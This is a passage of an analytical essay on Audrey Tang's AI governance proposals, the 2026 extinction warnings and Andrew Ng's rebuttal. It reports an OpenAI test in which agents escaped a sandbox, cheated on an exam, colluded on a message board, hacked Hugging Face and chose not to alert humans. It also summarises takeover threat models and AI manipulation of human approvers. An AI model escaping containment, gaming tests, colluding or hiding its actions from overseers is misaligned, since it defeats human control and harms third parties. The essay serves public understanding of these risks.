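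A town would need a procedure to do what this family could do through conversation. Tang pointed to Weval.org, a site she proposed with the Collective Intelligence Project, where people record exchanges with an AI and describe what a good answer would have been. This provides a way to collect complaints, but Tang did not explain who chooses between two residents who want opposite corrections, or who is allowed to make the change.

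### Science fiction and the personal computer

Huang asked whether shortages of chips and electricity might give everyone a chance to slow down. Tang described the extreme case, in which robots build chips without human help, all the way to the Moon, and people have almost no chance to steer. On whether humans would then live in pens under Skynet, the hostile computer of the *Terminator* films, she said the best case would be like Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, and "worst case everyone knows" (translation). Huang joked that they had read and watched too much science fiction. Tang agreed, but added 我不覺得現在的發展方向是這樣, "I don't think that's the direction things are going now" (translation), according to the Mandarin text on archive.tw.

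In Banks's novels, vastly intelligent machines called Minds run a rich and generous society, and humans live well without being in charge. Tang was describing the best outcome after people have lost control, which is very different from the outcome she wants.

Tang was optimistic because of the history of the personal computer. In the 1980s, no number of linked home computers could match a mainframe, but people bought them because they were good enough. She expects AI to develop similarly, and said that groups of computers in one region can already share some of the work of training a model over the ordinary internet.

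The comparison explains why small models will be popular, but it is less helpful for predicting whether large ones will stop growing. Personal computers spread, but companies also built enormous data centres, which now run the recommendation engines Tang complains about. She herself leaves Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, working for ten hours while she sleeps.

### When communities disagree

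Tang doesn't assume that communities are harmonious. She said that her father alone would not necessarily decide what it meant to care for the relationships around him. Her general answer to disagreement is bridging, the search for common ground that vTaiwan used in the Uber dispute. Tang has said in English that attentiveness covers the separate needs of subgroups as well as the common needs they haven't noticed. In its replies to objections, Civic AI adds that bridging is for conflicts of value, and that communities should not put established facts to a vote.

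Bridging works when an overlap exists. Otherwise, somebody still has to decide, and the losers need protection. Civic AI offers them basic rights and the freedom to leave with their data, but leaving is hard for a child or for someone whose whole family lives in the village.

Tang has said that the 2023 assemblies in Taipei and Tainan produced different rules for AI, and that she was happy with this. Her talk *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* (2025), given at Google DeepMind and posted on the forum LessWrong, proposes two principles for handling conflicts between communities. Local AIs should agree on shared rules for dealing with one another, and higher levels should step in only when a lower one can't solve the problem.

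A commenter there tested this with the case of a community whose AI has persuaded its members to practise mass cruelty. The commenter asked whether other communities may intervene, cut off its supplies or try to change its members' minds, and if so, what stops the cruel community from claiming the same right. Tang answered the commenter's earlier points, but the thread contains no reply to this one. Civic AI concedes that it has not settled who draws the boundaries of "local" or who has the authority to escalate a dispute.

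### The most capable models

Huang asked whether competing AI companies would ever adopt the six capacities voluntarily. He mentioned Fable 5, which Anthropic had to withdraw after the White House applied export controls (it returned on 1 July). Tang replied that the companies already agree that defenders should get the strongest hacking tools first, so that they can repair their systems. She argued that small models for Hakka or Indigenous languages are very unlikely to design a virus by accident, and that linking them would not suddenly create one giant model. She said the risk of losing control that way is tiny.

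That may be true of the models she wants people to build, but it does not restrain a company building something else. Her example also weakens the point about linking, because she said Fugu already performs at the frontier on many long tasks. It does so partly by calling on the large commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

On LessWrong, a commenter who uses the name plex made the objection in five steps:

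- Powerful systems drift towards pursuing long-term goals unless strong guarantees cover every successor they build.
- Systems that seek power tend to get more of it.
- As AIs improve themselves, people become too weak to steer them and easy to manipulate.
- Even if there are many AIs, they can strike a bargain and effectively merge, leaving humans out.
- Very capable systems find ways around whatever rules people impose.

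Another commenter disputed the first and third steps, arguing that nobody knows how fast such a drift would happen and that self-improvement might remain a collective process. A third commenter argued that any AIs without limits would have a huge advantage over those that stay within limits.

Tang called this last point "the central crux". She answered that it holds where attack is easier than defence, and that societies should therefore invest in defensive technology until cooperation becomes the stronger strategy. In an earlier call with plex, she had compared unlimited AI to Freon, the refrigerant that countries agreed to phase out because it damaged the ozone layer. Plex replied that no country had ever given up a technology of comparable economic and strategic value.

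She also distinguishes "vertical" alignment, which makes one AI loyal, from "horizontal" alignment, which keeps many loyal AIs from fuelling conflict. She says the 6-Pack is for horizontal alignment, which is a fair limit on the project. Civic AI also states this limit and calls the framework "partial protection" against an unlimited superintelligence, a more cautious claim than her answer to Huang.

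### Measuring relational health

"Relational health" is the quality of the connections among people, which is much harder to measure than clicks. Civic AI proposes one public measure for each capacity.

| Capacity | Public measure | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Representation gap | Which affected groups are missing from the record |
| Responsibility | Promise fidelity | How many obligations have a named owner who keeps them |
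| Competence | Verified execution rate | How many audited decisions stay within limits and leave a usable trace |
| Responsiveness | Trust-under-loss | Whether people trust the system more after a failure and a repair |
| Solidarity | Bridge index | Whether opposing groups join in and endorse shared decisions |
| Symbiosis | Exit readiness | Whether the system could shut down or hand over on schedule without harm |

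Six measures are harder to game than one, and an auditor can check several of them, such as whether a promise has a named owner. Civic AI argues that trust-under-loss and agreement across groups are very hard to fake because they depend on people who have reason to be hostile.

Tang gave Huang a reason to doubt this. She said chatbots apologise and plead in the first person, which makes people soften and excuse them. A system that apologises well could therefore raise trust after a failure without repairing anything. To avoid softening herself, Tang tells her own AI never to use the first person and to give her an interactive web page instead.

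Bridging has a similar weakness. Tang told Huang that developers can make agreement between distant groups the reward in training, which turns it into another score to maximise. A model could earn that reward by finding a real compromise or writing something so vague that each side hears what it wants. Civic AI says developers should keep training signals separate from public audits, but agreement across groups appears in both. It also proposes letting affected communities write their own tests as a safeguard. Those tests would catch problems that a laboratory misses, at least until companies start training on the published examples.

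## The 2026 statements on irreversible harm and human extinction

On 29 August 2026, Tang gave a public talk in Mandarin, "The Other Side of Alignment" (對齊的另一面). Her discussant was Tenzin Yangtso, who says she wrote about a third of *Plurality*. SayIt's *2026-08-29 Platform Originals* (2026) has the transcript. Tang proposed a general rule for AI: people should experiment freely where they can undo the harm, and test and restrain AI where they can't. Seventeen days later, she published a statement on human extinction.

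### Reverse alignment

Ordinary alignment changes an AI system to suit people. Reverse alignment (逆向對齊) means redesigning institutions and AI infrastructure so that people can understand, question, modify, repair and leave them. Yangtso opened with an audience question about whether the term decides who has to accommodate whom. Tang did not answer directly. In an English passage on SayIt, she proposes reshaping society "in the image of the tools we now use", including neural networks, which sounds like people adapting to AI. The August talk, by contrast, is mostly about giving people more power to refuse.

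Tang used three historical examples to explain why society shouldn't leave this to the market. British factories and mines harmed children for a generation or two before the law limited child labour and working hours. Cars and electricity became safer through the work of insurers, engineers and independent test centres. Internet engineers moved faster because they didn't need permission. One person could write a server, another a browser, and others could adopt the result if they liked it. In each case, she said, people needed to know what was happening, to complain, and to switch to something else. She wants AI to develop like the internet, so that children don't grow up before protections arrive.

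But the internet also produced the recommendation engines that Tang blames for polarisation. Two people who can launch a useful protocol without asking anyone can launch a harmful program the same way.

### Harm that people can undo

Tang's example was a test at OpenAI in July. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and data. She thought the damage was probably reversible, since Hugging Face could repair its servers, but that a hospital that lost its systems for a day or two would be in serious trouble. She said international work on AI governance now consists of identifying irreversible harms and building institutions around them. Outside those areas, small groups can try things, make mistakes and copy what works.

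Tang's rule is a sensible way to decide where inspection matters most, but it depends on sorting harms correctly in advance. Yangtso pointed out that a language, a craft or a caring relationship may not recover once broken off, even with better tools. Such losses can come from ordinary, gradual use of AI, which the rule would mostly not cover.

Tang's division of harms into reversible and irreversible is open to dispute too. In SayIt's English version of the talk, she calls a flood of false information reversible and a concentration of power irreversible. She was arguing against a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the law allowed only three companies' models, she said, a whole society would depend on those companies to tell it what was true. That is a serious danger, but releasing a model's weights is also irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies.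 By her rule, a powerful open model needs strict testing before release, but she did not explain what should happen to one that fails.

### Three layers of records

Yangtso asked how many layers a workable system would need. Tang named three, and wanted a complete record of each:

- Before release, developers test for irreversible consequences, such as help with biological or cyber weapons.
- During use, people can report errors, and the developer has to make repairs within a set time and under a controlled version number.
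- Public feedback goes into the written principles that guide a model's training, and the developer proves that the next round of training used the revised text.

For the second layer, Tang described a chatbot that pushed some vulnerable users deeper into psychosis. She blamed the researchers for taking so long to fix this, not for failing to foresee it. Some of those users may never have fully recovered, so the layer meant for ordinary mistakes can also involve irreversible harm.

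She complained that AI companies don't follow the normal practices of software makers. When she installed a test version of Apple's macOS that day, she could check its build number and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. But she said a company can replace "model 4.5", which she didn't identify further, with a 降智 ("dumbed-down") version without changing the name (translation). She gave no evidence of a specific case. In her other example, a company fixed the psychosis problem in "model 4.0", and some users found that "model 5" had lost all its empathy. That model did have a new number, so better version records would not have settled its users' disagreement about what counted as a repair.

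The third layer is the hardest to verify. Tang proposed listing every component in a model with its hash, and giving outsiders a way to replay an answer using the same model and input. This could prove which model gave an answer, but not which principles shaped its training. To check the principles, an inspector would need the training records or have to repeat some of the training.

Companies also worry that inspectors will steal their models. Tang's solution is a sealed computing centre that neither side controls, where the company brings the model, the evaluator brings the questions, and both see only the result. She said only the older Gemini 2.5 seemed to have gone through such an evaluation, and that other companies were resisting.

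### How affected people name a risk

Developers usually test for risks they have already named. Yangtso asked how a new problem could get into those tests, especially when the people it affects speak a language that is rare in the training data. Tang gave the example of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model that another developer had retrained on principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Tibetan speakers with enough data could adapt the retrained model again. This example shows how a community can make its own model, but not how it can get a test added to someone else's.

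Tang's later suggestion of an Andon cord came closer to an answer. On Japanese production lines, a worker pulls the cord once to slow the line and twice to stop it, and colleagues treat reporting a fault as praiseworthy. Tang suggested adding something similar to the group chats where companies already answer customers. She also mentioned Mozilla's Common Voice, through which communities donate recordings so that software can understand them when they report harm. Yangtso added that unless affected people have the standing to raise new questions, even complete records become "a closed archive" (translation).

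Tang was less confident in the usual safeguard, which is to have a person approve each important decision. She said an AI can learn what that person likes to see and write proposals so long and impressive that the person approves everything. She compared the approver to a hamster in a wheel, running hard with no control over the direction.

### The September statement

Tang posted her statement on Facebook on 15 September. *AI 滅世在即* (林, 2026) reported the Mandarin text at length for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The same day, Tang published her own English version, *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026).

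Tang was responding to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and had written that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, confirmed that they meant it and put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years. Tang said such claims were not new in AI circles, but this one had spread because safety researchers inside the labs were speaking up. She called both men friends and compared them to the first row of a breakwater, reporting that they could not hold back the wave for much longer. She recalled signing the 2023 statement that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

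Tang gives no probability of her own in either version. She had written in an English column about the OpenAI incident, SayIt's *Has AI gone critical* (2026), that she did not believe "a runaway ending is inevitable". Asked on Japanese television six days after the September statement whether AI would lead to human extinction, she replied that irreversible harm was already serious trouble, even without extinction, according to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026). She imagined AI destroying the video calls and shared documents that countries would need in order to coordinate during the next pandemic.

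This helps in practice because people who disagree about extinction can still agree to protect hospitals and networks. But the probability of extinction matters when deciding how much to give up to prevent it. A one-in-ten chance that everyone dies would justify far more drastic measures than the risk of a long internet outage.

### Tang's versions of the OpenAI incident

In the July column, Tang described models that left their "exam hall" to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. In the August talk, Tang described the agents' message board as a 邪教 ("cult") whose members thought hacking Hugging Face would make them immortal. The September statement again referred to cheating in an exam and mentioned hundreds of agents conspiring, none of which tried to tell a human.

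OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports the exam version. The agents were trying to pass a very difficult test, and shared discoveries on a message board they had improvised. Some called themselves a "swarm" or "collective", but OpenAI's account mentions neither a cult nor immortality. Tang may have been embellishing a detail from her July column, which cited Reuters' sources on notes that told future models how to escape. "Cult" does fit OpenAI's finding that agents adopted each other's goals and sometimes dropped their own objections. But "immortality" suggests that the agents wanted to survive, when they were mostly trying to get a better score. The exam version also fits Tang's argument better, because Tang has long warned about systems that maximise a score.

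Tang's reference to "hundreds" of agents is accurate. Greenblatt (2026), summarising an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 that joined the attack. Tang acknowledged in August that some agents had stayed out. OpenAI says that some objected to particular tactics or tried to stop the transfer of private data. The claim that none told a human has only second-hand support. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets the investigators' report as showing that the agents unanimously decided against telling one.

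Tang also said that the cheating came to light only because it had harmed another company. That is how the public learned of it, but people inside OpenAI had seen parts of it earlier. One team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that staff decided the test could continue.

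### Whether the ozone analogy holds

In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading labs asked the US government to support international cooperation on the pace of AI self-improvement. By mid-September, the companies were promising restraint. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work permanently on site, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon did the same. Tang asked why anyone would need an international agreement if companies could restrain themselves voluntarily, and answered that the first company to stop falls behind a rival that has promised nothing.

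Tang returned to the ozone comparison she had used with the LessWrong commenter plex. By her account, investors made managers switch refrigerants only after an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, set a deadline for ending the harmful ones. This account is more realistic than her August prediction that not many people would let things go as far as AI-designed viruses because the danger was too irreversible, since people can recognise a danger and still race towards it.

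The analogy works for the fear of moving first, because a common deadline means no company has to give something up alone. It doesn't address plex's objection about how much a country would be giving up. AI is also harder to police than a chemical, which governments can name and whose sale they can control. The model that did most of the damage in July was an internal one that OpenAI had never planned to release. A treaty can limit gradual damage after it has begun, but that doesn't help if one accident is enough to cause irreversible harm.

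Tang doesn't say in the statement what the rules would forbid, who would enforce them, or what would happen to a country that refused. Any agreement would also need US support, and President Trump had already dismissed the warnings, according to Newtalk's *Google前研究員也發聲 警告AI恐消滅全人類* (2026).

### What households can change

Until there are rules, Tang recommends using small models for everyday tasks, including ones that run offline on a phone. She suggests OpenWorker, a free tool from the computer scientist Andrew Ng that keeps a person's work on their own computer, to make switching models easy. She argues that even before the ozone treaty, shoppers could choose a fridge that didn't harm the ozone layer, and the English version adds that "we can still vote with our consumption."

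These are good ways to protect privacy and avoid dependence on one company, but they probably have little effect on the most dangerous models. No customer could have boycotted the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody outside OpenAI could buy it. Small models also often come from the same labs as large ones. Tang told BS-TBS that Sol, one of OpenAI's large models, had carried out the later training of Luna, one of the company's small models. In her ozone story, the deadline rather than shoppers made industry change.

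Large buyers have more influence. In August, Tang described a purchasing rule from her time at the Ministry of Digital Affairs that barred one supplier from providing two adjacent layers of the same system. This gave each supplier a reason to keep records, in case the other blamed it for a fault. If governments and big companies refused to buy AI without such records, the labs would have to pay attention.

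She also advises against working alone with an AI. She wants people to bring it into group chats and shared documents, ask it to explain each decision, and let anyone call a stop. The Mandarin text ends with a paragraph missing from the English, in which she says the second and third rows of the breakwater are "in our hands" (translation).

The OpenAI case supports giving people the right to stop a test more than having extra people present. Several people saw warning signs, but nobody stopped the tests in time. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It also says that if its monitoring software had been running on those tests, it would have caught the agents more than a day before the breach. A household can copy the stop rule for its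 own AI, but only the lab's staff or a regulator can apply it inside a lab.

### Whether Tang wants a slowdown

Tang does not call for a general slowdown in the September statement. In the BS-TBS interview, where she addressed the question most clearly, she said that growing capabilities were good in themselves, but that society had to be able to check for damage at the same pace. She compared "AI" to "means of transport", a term that covers everything from bicycles to rockets. She said that translation and other uses she considers safe should keep accelerating, but that developers of systems "even further beyond our understanding than rockets" should move the computing power to safer uses.

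Moving computing power away from the most advanced systems would slow them down a great deal and might stop them, so Tang's position is stricter than it first sounds, at least for the models Coxon and Hubinger fear. Her reason is that each ability needs its own kind of check. Inspectors can work out how to test an AI that only folds proteins or only folds clothes, but testing one that does everything is much harder.

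Tang's comparison is less helpful for deciding which models to restrict. Bicycles and rockets are easy to tell apart, but the same general model can translate a letter, write code and persuade a voter. A government would have to decide which abilities or how much computing power put a model in the restricted group, and Tang gave no threshold.

### Andrew Ng's objection

Two days after Tang recommended his software, Ng told Bloomberg TV that talk of AI causing human extinction was more science fiction than science. *AI會毀滅人類* (李, 2026) reported the interview in Mandarin for Business Next. Ng suspected that the warnings had to do with publicity, fundraising or using regulation to keep out competitors. He recalled that people at leading labs had once called GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, too dangerous to release, but said that anyone can now download a model stronger than GPT-4 and the world has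 survived.

The suspicion about motives doesn't fit Coxon well, since he gave up his job, and a self-interested warning can still be true. The history of false alarms is a better argument because it gives people a reason to distrust confident predictions from the labs, though it can't show that much more capable models will be safe.

Ng compared AI to early aircraft. The Wright brothers could not control their planes perfectly, and some early flights killed people, but engineers learned from the crashes. He blamed much of the Hugging Face incident on OpenAI's weak safeguards, and OpenAI's findings partly support him. The protections it gives customers were not running during the tests, and its normal ChatGPT setup can make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. But OpenAI also found that training had rewarded complex cheating, and stronger containment would limit the effects of that problem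 without fixing it.

Ng fears that slowing all AI would also slow efforts to fix it. Tang agrees that not everything should slow down, and both favour open models and testing in closed environments. They disagree most about whether engineers can rely on learning from accidents. After a plane crash, other engineers are still alive to study the wreckage, but Tang's rule is for accidents that might leave no engineers alive. Ng thinks nothing in AI's recent progress is dangerous on that scale.
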